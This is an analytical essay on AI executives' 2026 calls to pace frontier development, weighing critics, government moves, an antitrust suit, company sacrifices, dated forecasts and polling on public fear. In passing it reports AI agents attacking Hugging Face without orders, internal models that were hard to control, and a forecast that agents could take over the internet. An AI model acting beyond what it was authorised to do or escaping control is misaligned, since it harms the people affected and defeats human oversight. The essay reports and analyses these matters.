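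Hong reported that Huang also told CBS the AI leaders did not really want new laws and were instead "asking to be relieved of the laws we do have". He was wrong about liability, at least by November. In his second essay on pacing, Amodei wrote that new rules should not weaken a victim's right to sue, and that a company that obeys them should still be liable if it is careless. But Huang had a point about competition law, because Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that rival companies could discuss safety together.

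President Trump went further than Huang, calling the essay's premise a "sick conspiracy" on 14 September and writing that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also posted that AI taking over the world was a "HOAX". Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply don't fit a hoax, which requires people who know their story is false. Anthropic also hadn't invented the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI had described in its own technical report. Trump's more serious objection was that pacing would give up America's lead over China, a concern that Amodei's limit is meant to address.

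Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's head, also opposed a coordinated slowdown. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that some technology leaders resented the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own. A company with good safeguards might reasonably resent this, but confidence in its own engineers does not solve the competitive problem Amodei raised, in which a careful company loses ground to a careless one.

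David Sacks's challenge was harder to dismiss. He said that if Anthropic and OpenAI believed their warnings, they should slow down on their own, and that if they would not, people could fairly suspect them of using fear to capture regulation. Anthropic had already argued that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" but would not create the wider deliberation that was missing (quoted in Downes's 2026 commentary on *We Must Pace the Frontier*). That is probably true of a complete stop, but it is a poor excuse for doing nothing, because a company can slow down a little, or stop one risky practice, without giving up its place. Anthropic did slow down a little in November.

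### Critics who distrusted the plan

Dave Karpf, a professor at George Washington University who studies technology and politics, thought Amodei was sincere but did not want the industry to regulate itself. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) focused on the embedded evaluators, whom Amodei had compared to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf wrote that those supervisors have power because the government requires them and can punish a bank that ignores them, whereas the evaluators at Anthropic would be there at the company's invitation.

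Karpf also asked who would pay the evaluators. He had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argued that an evaluator who earned a fifth as much as the person at the next desk, for similar work, would sooner or later apply for that person's job. If evaluators earned the same, the money would probably come from people with an interest in Anthropic. He drew a comparison with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal.

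Amodei has answered half of this. He had already called on governments to require evaluators at other frontier companies, and in November he proposed a law to make them compulsory. A law would make the evaluators harder to dismiss, but they might still hope to work for the company they were inspecting. Only good pay from an independent source, or a ban on taking a job at the company straight afterwards, would deal with that.

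In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball argued that the industry had imposed the story of an AI apocalypse on everyone else, and that journalists had assumed the people who build AI must know best. He is right that training models does not make someone an expert on the fate of civilisation. But his own history of the idea begins outside the companies, with Stephen Hawking and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, so the companies did not start the story, though they may have amplified it. Ball also thinks the real argument is about framing rather than probabilities, which leaves him with little to say about the agents that attacked Hugging Face, since they were dangerous however the debate is framed.

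Lennard found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres was growing and school districts were banning AI from classrooms. The events of the previous three weeks explain it better. METR published its investigation on 26 August, Coxon resigned on 8 September and Amodei's essay followed four days later. Her complaint about attention is more persuasive, since people spent a week arguing about extinction instead of data centres.

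Hall reported in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that security specialists think the incidents already on record call for tighter oversight rather than panic. People who think extinction is science fiction can support that too, because a company whose software breaks into another company's computers has already done harm. Gary Marcus likewise doubts the technology but wants strict regulation. In 2023 he preferred pausing mass releases to pausing research, and research is the main target of Amodei's plan.

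### What governments did

Trump did not change his mind about regulation, saying that existing criminal and civil law could deal with AI. On 19 September he announced that he would create an "AI Force", modelled on the Space Force, and appoint an AI czar. He gave no names or dates for either.

His administration was more willing to act than his posts suggested. President Xi Jinping visited the United States later in September, and afterwards the US government announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Setting up the channel suggests that the government did not consider the risk a hoax. The White House also issued an Accord on Super Intelligence. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators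 across the industry.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this agreement (Voice of America, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026).

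It is hard to say how much of this the warnings caused. The September visit was scheduled before Amodei's essay could have influenced anyone, but AI might have received less attention there without the warnings. Altman was reportedly invited to the state dinner (Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). Amodei had just told CBS that he held "a hawkish position on China".

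Despite the calls for action, Congress has not yet passed a law that paces AI. Leicht and Singer (2026) wrote in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that most institutions, including governments, cannot keep up with AI's capabilities. In his November essay, Amodei outlined a federal law that would require companies to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, and to submit it to testing by the government or government-licensed organisations. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. After building a much more capable model, a company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later ones.

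That waiting period counts against the suspicion of regulatory capture, because it would restrict the leading companies first. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with him about state laws and liability but considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". He doubts the company can lead others towards better practices without also drawing them into a faster race.

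### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after the first essay, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports their claim that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors.

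American competition law forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they sell. A company may legally decide on its own to improve its products more slowly, even if its rivals do the same, so the subscribers must show that the companies made an agreement. Three executives praised a fourth's essay on the day it appeared, but that is weak evidence of an agreement. Altman promised to follow Anthropic in admitting evaluators, but this does not restrict what a company sells. The second step of Amodei's plan, in which companies would agree to limit the speed of progress, is much closer to what the law forbids, and he acknowledged this when he wrote that it would need government support.

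Altman thought safety work need not wait for an antitrust waiver. The US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Congress could avoid the antitrust problem by setting the limits itself, because companies are not conspiring when they obey a law.

The lawsuit also conflicts with the objection that the call to slow down was hype, although both rest on suspicion of the same statements. The subscribers believe the call was real enough to deprive them of better chatbots, while the critics who call it marketing believe the companies had no intention of slowing down.

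### What the companies gave up

Personal sacrifices help to show which of them is closer to the truth. Coxon gave up money by resigning ten weeks before his employer's stock-market listing, though how much depends on the shares he had already earned and could keep.

The companies' early steps were cheaper. By November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. They may report incidents that embarrass it, but it admitted them voluntarily and can presumably end the arrangement. OpenAI gave up some sales by delaying Astra. The delay was short, because Epoch AI, a research group, was already comparing a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, with Anthropic's best public model on 17 November, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

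OpenAI also postponed its stock-market listing. Doing so for safety would be a large sacrifice, but the delay is little evidence of the company's fears because it had ordinary financial reasons to wait. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) put OpenAI's adjusted operating loss for the third quarter at $10.9 billion.

Karpf had written in September that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public", and on 19 November Anthropic went ahead with the largest initial public offering on record. It offered 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion, and first-day trading valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

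Karpf's objection is strong. Money from the listing can pay for more computing power, and a company with public shareholders faces more pressure to grow. Amodei could reply that he founded Anthropic on the theory that it has to stay near the front to influence other companies, and that staying there is expensive. He might be right, but the same theory would justify almost any profitable decision, so the listing is not evidence that he was willing to put safety first. It does show that months of warnings from Anthropic's own staff had not frightened investors away.

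On 30 November, eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced in his second essay that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He wrote that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic also paused the release of new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making AI more capable.

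The AI Futures Project estimated what these measures would achieve. The figures below are the medians Lifland reports from its model, and he stresses that they are very uncertain.

| Measure | AI fully automates AI research | AI automates nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every company | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later |

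The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the delay's length. This is probably because research continues during the delay, so the model that Anthropic starts training in January will benefit from six more weeks of improved methods. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. He also wants a full pause, which gives him some reason to find half measures disappointing.

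Six weeks is a long time to give competitors in a close race, so the decision is fair evidence that Amodei means what he says, even if it delays AI development by only days. Investors did not seem to mind, though other news may have raised the share price. Anthropic's shares had fallen below $83 within a week of the listing, but Fortune reported that they stood about 45 percent above that price on 4 December, four days after the announcement.

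Amodei hoped for at least one extra year. By Lifland's figures, even the 60- to 90-day wait would provide less than half of that. Amodei's full programme might come closer, because it includes other limits and would let an agency lengthen the wait, but Anthropic's actions so far do not.

On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many people at the two companies no longer thought their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones, and both companies had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model inside the company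 does not make it safe.

This supports Coxon's claim that the fear inside the laboratories is real. It also advertises powerful secret models five days after Anthropic's listing, which may look suspicious. But a product that its makers cannot control is a liability to customers and shareholders, and an executive who wanted to raise the share price could have leaked a better story.

### Predictions still open

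Several claims from these months have dates, so outsiders can check them. Amodei had already made a dated forecast in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He forecast "Powerful AI" if companies kept scaling up their models for another year or two, using the term for systems that surpass leading human experts in most fields.

| Claim | Speaker | When to score it |
|---|---|---|
| A swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the internet | Amodei | March to September 2027 |
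| "Powerful AI" arrives if scaling continues | Amodei | June 2027 to June 2028 |
| AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Coxon, on his colleagues' beliefs | End of 2030 at the latest |
| No chance that the world ends by 2030 | Huang | End of 2030 |
| AI could cure most major diseases in 5 to 10 years | Amodei | September 2031 to September 2036 |
| More than a 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone within ten years | Hubinger | September 2036 |

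The first of these is the most useful test, because it comes soon and does not involve the end of the world. The prediction would be correct if, by 12 September 2027, agents had seized a large part of the internet without orders, or careful tests had shown that they could. It would be wrong if the best agents at that date were plainly unable to do so. If no takeover happens and nobody has run such tests, it will remain unsettled.

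Nobody would be left to confirm a correct prediction of extinction, and a decade in which humanity survived would barely count against an estimate as low as Hubinger's. Huang's prediction will almost certainly look correct on 1 January 2031, but so would an estimate that put the risk at 5 percent.

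## Whether the warnings made the public afraid

In mid-September 2026, a few days after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, nearly two-thirds of Americans told pollsters that AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, concluded that the public was "buying what AI leaders are saying". The warnings may explain the fear, but in the same years AI also entered offices and classrooms, and data centres went up near people's homes. Any of this could have worried people even if Amodei and Sam Altman had said nothing.

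If a warning frightened people, pollsters who asked the same question before and after it should find that worry had risen. People who heard the warning should also be more worried than similar people who did not, and nothing else that happened in those weeks should explain the rise equally well. Few polls allow even the before-and-after comparison. Our World in Data, which publishes long-run statistics, notes that most surveys about AI capture a single moment and that comparable figures over time are rare.

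### A question repeated since 2023

One useful exception comes from the polling company YouGov. On 3 April 2023 it asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were, if at all, about "the possibility" that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth" (YouGov, 2023). It has repeated the question since, usually with 1,000 to 2,000 people. The table combines that first result with figures from a second YouGov poll a few days later and another in November (YouGov, 2023), the late 2024 figure in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, and two figures from YouGov (2025).

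| When | Very or somewhat concerned | Warnings shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 46% | The pause letter |
| 7 to 11 April 2023 | 46% | The pause letter |
| 20 November 2023 | 43% | The extinction statement and the British summit |
| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 36% | The dispute over SB 1047 |
| March 2025 | 37% | |
| 27 to 30 June 2025 | 43% | Amodei's forecast about office jobs |

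The extinction statement of May 2023 is the best test because it was about exactly what YouGov asked. Concern was slightly lower that November than in April, and a year later it had fallen another seven points. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that each warning adds to the public's fear. But YouGov's series begins days after the pause letter, so the letter may already have raised concern above its usual level, and the later fall may show that effect wearing off.

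Concern rose again between March and June 2025, from 37 to 43 percent. If both polls had a margin of error of 4 points, as the June one did, the margin on the difference between them is

√(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7 points,

so the rise is only just larger than chance would easily produce. Amodei had made his forecast about office jobs a month before the June poll, which makes him a natural suspect. But the answers about jobs point the other way. In June 35 percent of American workers told YouGov they were worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI, the same share as in July 2023. The share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their own industry had fallen to 31 percent, from 48 percent in August 2024. It would be strange if a warning about jobs had made people more afraid of extinction and no more afraid for their jobs.

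YouGov also found that the share of respondents who expected AI's effects on society to be negative rose from 34 percent in December 2024 to 41 percent in April 2025, before Amodei spoke, and then to 47 percent in June. He may have contributed to the increase after April, but he can't have started the rise.

### Why only liberals became more worried

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports levels of concern by political outlook up to September 2026. In 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned. By September 2026, 61 percent of liberals and 44 percent of conservatives were.

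If the leaders had simply frightened everyone who heard them, conservatives would have become more worried too. Conservatives may have heard less of the warnings or trusted the speakers less. Or the warnings may have raised concern on both sides, and President Trump, who called an AI takeover a hoax, may have lowered it again among his supporters. In that case the leaders would still have had an effect, but whether it lasted would have depended on people's politics. From two readings three years apart, we can't tell which explanation is right, or whether liberals changed their minds in September 2026 or long before.

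Other polls suggest that much of the split came earlier. In August 2023, 75 percent of Democrats and 78 percent of Republicans believed that AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race, according to WIOD's *Poll* (2023), a radio station's report on another YouGov survey. Clearer Thinking, which studied 16 worries about AI, found that politics had no statistically significant effect on overall concern. By April 2026, 53 percent of Republican voters viewed AI favourably and 61 percent of Democratic voters viewed it unfavourably, Fox News (2026) reported. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the parties changed places in their confidence in AI between late 2024 and August 2026.

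Trump returned to office in January 2025 enthusiastic about AI and with several technology executives beside him. Liberals who distrusted him had reason to become more suspicious of AI, whatever Amodei said about it. The same partisan gap appears on questions that have little to do with the leaders' warnings. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked people in February and March 2026 about building new data centres in their area, 57 percent of Democrats and 38 percent of Republicans were opposed.

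Many conservatives are also worried about AI. The share who worry that it could end the human race has held steady at 44 percent, and 60 percent of Trump voters in the September poll that Landymore described saw at least a moderate risk of this.

### The polls of autumn 2026

That poll came from the news outlet Politico. The company Public First interviewed 2,064 adults online from 13 to 15 September, the three days after Amodei's first essay on pacing. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17 percent thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 percent called the risk significant and 26 percent called it moderate, a total of 63 percent. Landymore adds that 22 percent saw a very small risk or none. His word "terrified" fits the people who answered "almost certain" better than those who called the risk moderate,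 since a person can see a moderate risk without being terrified of it.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people and wanted to slow development rather than stop it. They were also hopeful about scientific advances.

At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73 percent of adults very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. But when Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own. The leaders have warned about both, but in September Amodei and Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, had talked mostly about AI that escapes human control. If the public had simply absorbed their message, more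 people would probably have chosen the agents.

None of these results shows that a majority became afraid that month. In October 2025, nearly a year earlier, YouGov surveyed 1,770 adults for Yahoo, and 53 percent already thought AI was likely to destroy humanity one day, according to Android Central.

### How the wording changes the answer

The table shows why these figures are not evidence of a rise from 43 percent to 73. Its lower rows include an August 2025 survey of 1,128 people, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and a June 2026 poll of 3,008 voters by The Argument, a political magazine.

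| Question, in short | When | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Are you concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival? | September 2026 | 73% concerned |
| How big is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | September 2026 | 63% at least moderate, 37% at least significant |
| Is AI likely to destroy humanity one day? | October 2025 | 53% likely |
| Are you concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race? | June 2025 | 43% concerned |
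| Is human extinction from AI likely? | June 2026 | About a quarter |
| What are the likeliest causes of human extinction? (up to three) | August 2025 | 16% include AI |

The highest figures come from questions about what AI "could" do. People can agree that something could happen without thinking it likely, and about three-quarters already agreed in August 2023, when YouGov asked whether AI could someday pose such a threat. "Concerned about the possibility" is also ambiguous. People can say yes because they think extinction is likely, or because it would be terrible even though they doubt it will happen.

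The lowest figure has a different problem, which is that people could choose only three causes of extinction. Many used a choice on nuclear war (55 percent) or climate change (34 percent), which left fewer for AI. Democrats were more affected by this limit, because 56 percent of them chose climate change, compared with 12 percent of Republicans. That may explain why only 12 percent of Democrats named AI, compared with 18 percent of Republicans, which looks like the opposite of the later split.

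YouGov saw in 2023 that merely naming a danger makes people worry about it. In the second April poll, 43 percent were concerned about the human race ending for any reason, but 46 percent were concerned about AI ending it. These answers are inconsistent, because anyone worried about extinction by AI is worried about extinction. AI ranked only fifth of the nine dangers on YouGov's list, behind nuclear weapons, world war, a pandemic and climate change.

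### Before and after September

The fairest way to judge how the September warnings affected the public is to compare answers to questions that pollsters had also asked earlier in the year. In February, 63 percent of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In October, after weeks of headlines about losing control of AI, the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC published almost the same figure, with 64 percent saying AI was developing too fast (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

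The two polls are not exactly comparable, because 16 percent of people told Pew they were not sure, while almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll gave an opinion. Two simple ways of adjusting for this both fail to show a rise in the share who said "too fast". If we leave out Pew's undecided, the February share becomes 63/84, or 75 percent, and the October figure looks like a fall. If we assume that none of the undecided would have said "too fast", the two polls agree.

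Americans were already gloomy about AI six months before Coxon resigned. When Quinnipiac repeated its question in September, 53 percent thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. In an NBC News survey of 1,000 registered voters from around the start of March, 57 percent thought AI's drawbacks outweighed its benefits (Washington Times, 2026).

Some evidence suggests that the public did become more worried. Reuters published *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) on 22 September. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll taken with The Economist from 18 to 21 September, in which 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*,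 published in the week of the warnings, reports that worry was growing in Britain too. People may therefore have come to take the dangers more seriously in September without changing their already poor view of AI's speed and its effect on daily life.

Separate polls can't show whether individuals changed their minds, but a panel can, because researchers interview the same people again. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes one such panel, with 1,330 adults interviewed in February and March and 1,320 in June and July, most of them the same people. With a third round after September, researchers could compare people who followed the warnings with people who ignored them.

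### What happens when researchers show people the warnings

Experiments avoid the problem of timing because the researchers decide at random who sees a warning. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the best-known ones to test the distraction objection. In three preregistered online experiments, whose plan they published before collecting any data, a total of 10,800 people read news headlines. Some headlines presented AI as a catastrophic risk, others described the harm it does now, and others described its benefits.

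People who read about catastrophe became more concerned about it but no less concerned about present harms, which worried participants much more throughout. The critics are therefore right that such stories can frighten people, at least for the duration of a survey, but this evidence goes against their claim that the new fear displaces concern about present harms.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of research on treating AI as if it were human, says the result counts against the idea that each person has a fixed supply of worry, but does not settle what happens to funding, expertise or regulators' attention. The overview contrasts the result with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can hide harms that researchers have already documented. Warnings could take up policymakers' time even if they did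 not displace the public's other worries, but Swoboda and colleagues looked for that effect and found little of it.

The experiments also measure only what one more warning does to people who have already heard many. Participants read a few headlines in a survey, which is little compared with years of news, and those who read the other headlines had lived through those years too. An effect measured within minutes may also be gone by the next week, which would explain how warnings can raise concern in an experiment while YouGov's figures drifted downwards in 2023 and 2024.

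YouGov ran a smaller experiment in its second poll of April 2023. It asked one group whether they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. A second group first read that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for one, citing "profound risks to society and humanity". A third group read this and also the critics' reply that the letter exaggerated. The warning made little difference to support, which was 57 percent in the first group, 61 percent in the second and 60 percent in the third. With about 330 people in each group, a four-point gap is well within the range of chance.

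The two April polls allow a similar but rougher comparison. In the first, people read about the letter and its "profound risks" before YouGov asked about extinction. In the second, they did not, and the result was still 46 percent. The comparison is only suggestive, because YouGov also changed several other things, including a set of questions about the end of humanity that might have raised concern by itself.

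None of these experiments separates the effect of the speaker from that of the message. To find out whether executives are especially frightening, a researcher would have to give everyone the same warning, but attribute it to Amodei for some readers and to a professor with nothing to sell for others. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) used a similar design, randomly assigning AI experts to read a warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the software engineer Bill Joy or the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article that does not mention extinction. But the three warnings differ in their arguments as well as their authors, so any difference in the experts' reactions could come from either.

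About half of the people in Politico's poll thought the leaders who warn of extinction believe what they say, and 26 percent thought they were marketing their products. Only 24 percent of people in Quinnipiac's poll had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies. These answers are compatible, since a person can believe that Altman is frightened and still not trust him to run OpenAI. Some people may start from distrust and worry more about the leaders' conduct than about anything they say.

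Most people also hear the warnings second-hand. In a survey published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), social media, traditional news and science communicators were among Americans' main sources of information about AI. The institute campaigns against superintelligence, so it has a stake in what such surveys find, but this result does not obviously help its cause.

### Other reasons to be worried

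Worry about jobs is the strongest rival explanation. In August 2025, 62 percent of Americans told YouGov that AI would destroy more jobs than it created, and 7 percent expected the reverse. CBS News (2026) found in May 2026 that most people, young and old, expected fewer jobs. More workers now also worry about their own jobs. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) reports that 24 percent of employed Americans were concerned in May 2023 that AI might make their job obsolete, compared with 21 percent in April 2025 and 30 percent in March 2026.

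Amodei made his forecast during that last rise, so worry about jobs is not wholly separate from the warnings. But people had other sources for the idea that AI would take jobs. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down the motorway day and night. Amodei had warned about office workers, and Theusch could have pictured this just from having heard of self-driving trucks.

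Data centres and schools give people more immediate, visible reasons to object to AI than talk of extinction does. In Annenberg's survey, 49 percent of adults opposed new data centres in their area and 21 percent supported them, and by October the issue had become prominent in the midterm elections. In YouGov's August 2025 survey, 43 percent of people thought AI had already had a negative effect on education, while 29 percent saw a positive one. Someone annoyed with AI for these reasons may well answer a question about extinction more gloomily too.

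Films are the hardest cause to test. Stories about murderous machines are older than any AI company, and they presumably help people picture what Amodei describes. But films can't easily explain why younger adults are more afraid. In April 2023, 60 percent of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30 percent of those 65 and over, who have had far longer to watch such films. Younger people were also more worried about climate change and asteroids, so part of that gap comes from a general pessimism unrelated to AI.

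Using AI does not seem to reassure people about extinction either. In the same poll, 63 percent of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned, compared with 37 percent of those who never did. Frequent users may be more worried because they have seen what the tools can do, or only because they tend to be young. They were more optimistic about AI's wider effects. In June 2025, 51 percent of people who used it at least weekly expected it to be good for society, and 27 percent expected it to be bad. But by August 2026, Rutgers found that 48 percent of daily users were worried about AI, almost the same as in the whole population.

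The rogue agents' attack on Hugging Face is a different kind of rival cause of public fear. The leaders' September warnings were partly a response to the attack, which news outlets were also covering separately. If someone became afraid after reading both the news coverage and the essay, it would be odd to credit or blame the essay alone.

The warnings probably added somewhat to public concern, because experiments show that they can. But neither the extinction statement nor the September warnings produced a clear nationwide rise, and the largest measured change was among liberals, a political divide that the leaders did not create.

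### When fear itself does harm

Some critics think the fear is harmful in itself, whoever caused it. Jensen Huang gives the example of a young person who skips college. A documented case is the Canadian medical students who meant to avoid radiology, though the evidence covers only their intentions. Decisions like these can be expensive and hard to reverse, and the person who made the forecast doesn't bear the consequences.

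Fear can also help to cause what people are afraid of. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, uses the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a bank. If enough customers believe the bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if its accounts were sound. Jedlička argues that the most serious disruption may come partly from people's expectation of advanced AI, not only from the technology. Employers who stopped advertising jobs in 2025 until they knew what AI could do behaved a little like the bank's customers.

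But Jedlička's argument also helps the people who warn. He criticises forecasters who describe society sliding towards disaster without any real opposition, because people who see a danger usually resist it, and their resistance changes the outcome. A belief that AI will take control could lead voters to demand laws that prevent it. Whether fear makes the feared event more likely depends on what frightened people can do. A depositor can protect himself only by withdrawing his money, which weakens the bank, but a voter does not make AI more dangerous by asking for safety tests.

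So far most Americans seem to be reacting like the voter. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 percent were opposed. Given four options for the pace of development, 47 percent wanted to slow down and 30 percent wanted to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. People who had given up hope would have little reason to make these ordinary political demands.

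People who tell a pollster they are concerned are also not necessarily in distress. In April 2023, 18 percent of Americans said the human race was at least somewhat likely to end within ten years, from any cause. Presumably most of them still planned for life beyond those ten years. In The Argument's June 2026 poll, only 6 percent of voters ranked AI among their top two issues, although about a quarter thought it likely to cause extinction. These figures can still hide a smaller number of people who are badly frightened, and neither poll measures lost sleep, anxiety or abandoned plans.

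Anger may be a bigger problem than fear. The share of Americans who told Rutgers that AI made them angry rose from 19 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent in August 2026. Young adults are losing trust fastest. Gallup (2026) found that the share of 18- to 29-year-olds with no trust in businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 29 to 41 percent in a year. Angry people may join a campaign or vote, but a few have always done harm, and a leader who tells the public that his industry is risking their lives should expect some of them to take it personally. Leaders therefore have reason to state a risk exactly, including its conditions and uncertainty, and to say what people can usefully do about it.

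Silence would not have avoided the problem. Anger and loss of trust were already visible before the September warnings, and people opposed data centres or feared for their jobs without any prompting from Amodei. If the leaders had privately thought that AI might kill everyone and said nothing, the public would have been calmer only until someone like Coxon resigned and told them.

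## Whether an early warning is justified when the harm is late or never comes

In September 2026, the New York Times podcaster Ezra Klein asked Jensen Huang about Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI causes societal collapse. Huang replied that no research supported the figure and that it was not scientific just because a scientist had made it. He said of people who predict doom, "Their track record is literally horrible" (Scribner). As an example, he cited Hinton's failed advice to stop training radiologists (Dina, 2026, *'Don't ship the product'*).

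Philip Ball makes a similar complaint in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), which appeared under the claim that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong. Ball believes Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic, and Evan Hubinger, who still works there, meant what they wrote in September. But he objects that nobody asked how Hubinger had arrived at his 10 percent estimate, which seems to Ball "plucked out of thin air". He is equally unimpressed by optimists such as Demis Hassabis, who has forecast that AI could eliminate all disease in a decade or so.

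Hinton's mistake about radiologists is very little evidence about Coxon's or Hubinger's reliability, because a track record covers one person on one kind of question. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have also underestimated AI progress, since both used to think human-level AI was decades away. Anyone who discounts their warnings because of past errors should also discount those earlier reassuring estimates.

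*Fool's Expertise* (Cantrill, 2026) gives a better reason to hold the radiology forecast against Hinton. Cantrill, a software engineer who does not fear for humanity, argues that Hinton was wrong because he did not know what radiologists do all day, and that his claims about humanity's future are just as far outside his expertise. This objection is fair for the later steps of any extinction story, which involve armies, governments and biology, but less so for earlier steps that are close to Hinton's own field, such as whether AI will surpass people and whether its makers can control it. Cantrill's standard would also disqualify Huang, since nobody is an expert on human extinction.

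### A missed date and a refuted risk

When the harm predicted in a warning doesn't happen by the date given, the date was wrong, but the danger may still be real. The more likely a real danger would have been to cause harm by then, the more the missed date should weaken belief in it.

Suppose an observer thinks it 50 percent likely that a danger is real, and a forecaster names four dates in a row. If a real danger would have had an even chance of striking before each date, the observer's belief should fall like this as the dates pass:

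50% → 33% → 20% → 11% → 6%

If a real danger had a 5 percent chance of striking before each date, four dates passing without harm would lower the observer's belief in the danger only to about 45 percent.

The forecaster may also just be bad at dates. Observers can check whether the steps that were supposed to come before the harm have happened. If a doctor gives a patient a year to live and the patient survives it, a tumour that has kept growing suggests that the doctor misjudged the speed of the disease, while one that has disappeared suggests that the doctor misjudged the disease itself.

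Repeated missed dates should lower belief in a risk when the steps expected before the harm also fail to arrive and the forecaster keeps moving the date without changing the explanation. That has not happened with AI so far. The systems have become far more capable, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without orders. The missed dates are good evidence that no one can predict when AI's effects will arrive, but weak evidence that the danger is imaginary. Ten years of stalled progress, or of more capable models that were steadily easier to control, would be much stronger evidence.

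### When acting on a warning pays

Defenders of early warning say that we should judge a warning by the decision it supported at the time. Weather forecasters have long used a simple rule for such decisions. Acting on a warning pays when

*p* × *L* × *e* > *C*,

where *p* is the probability of the harm, *L* is the loss it would cause, *e* is the share of that loss that acting would avert, and *C* is the cost of acting.

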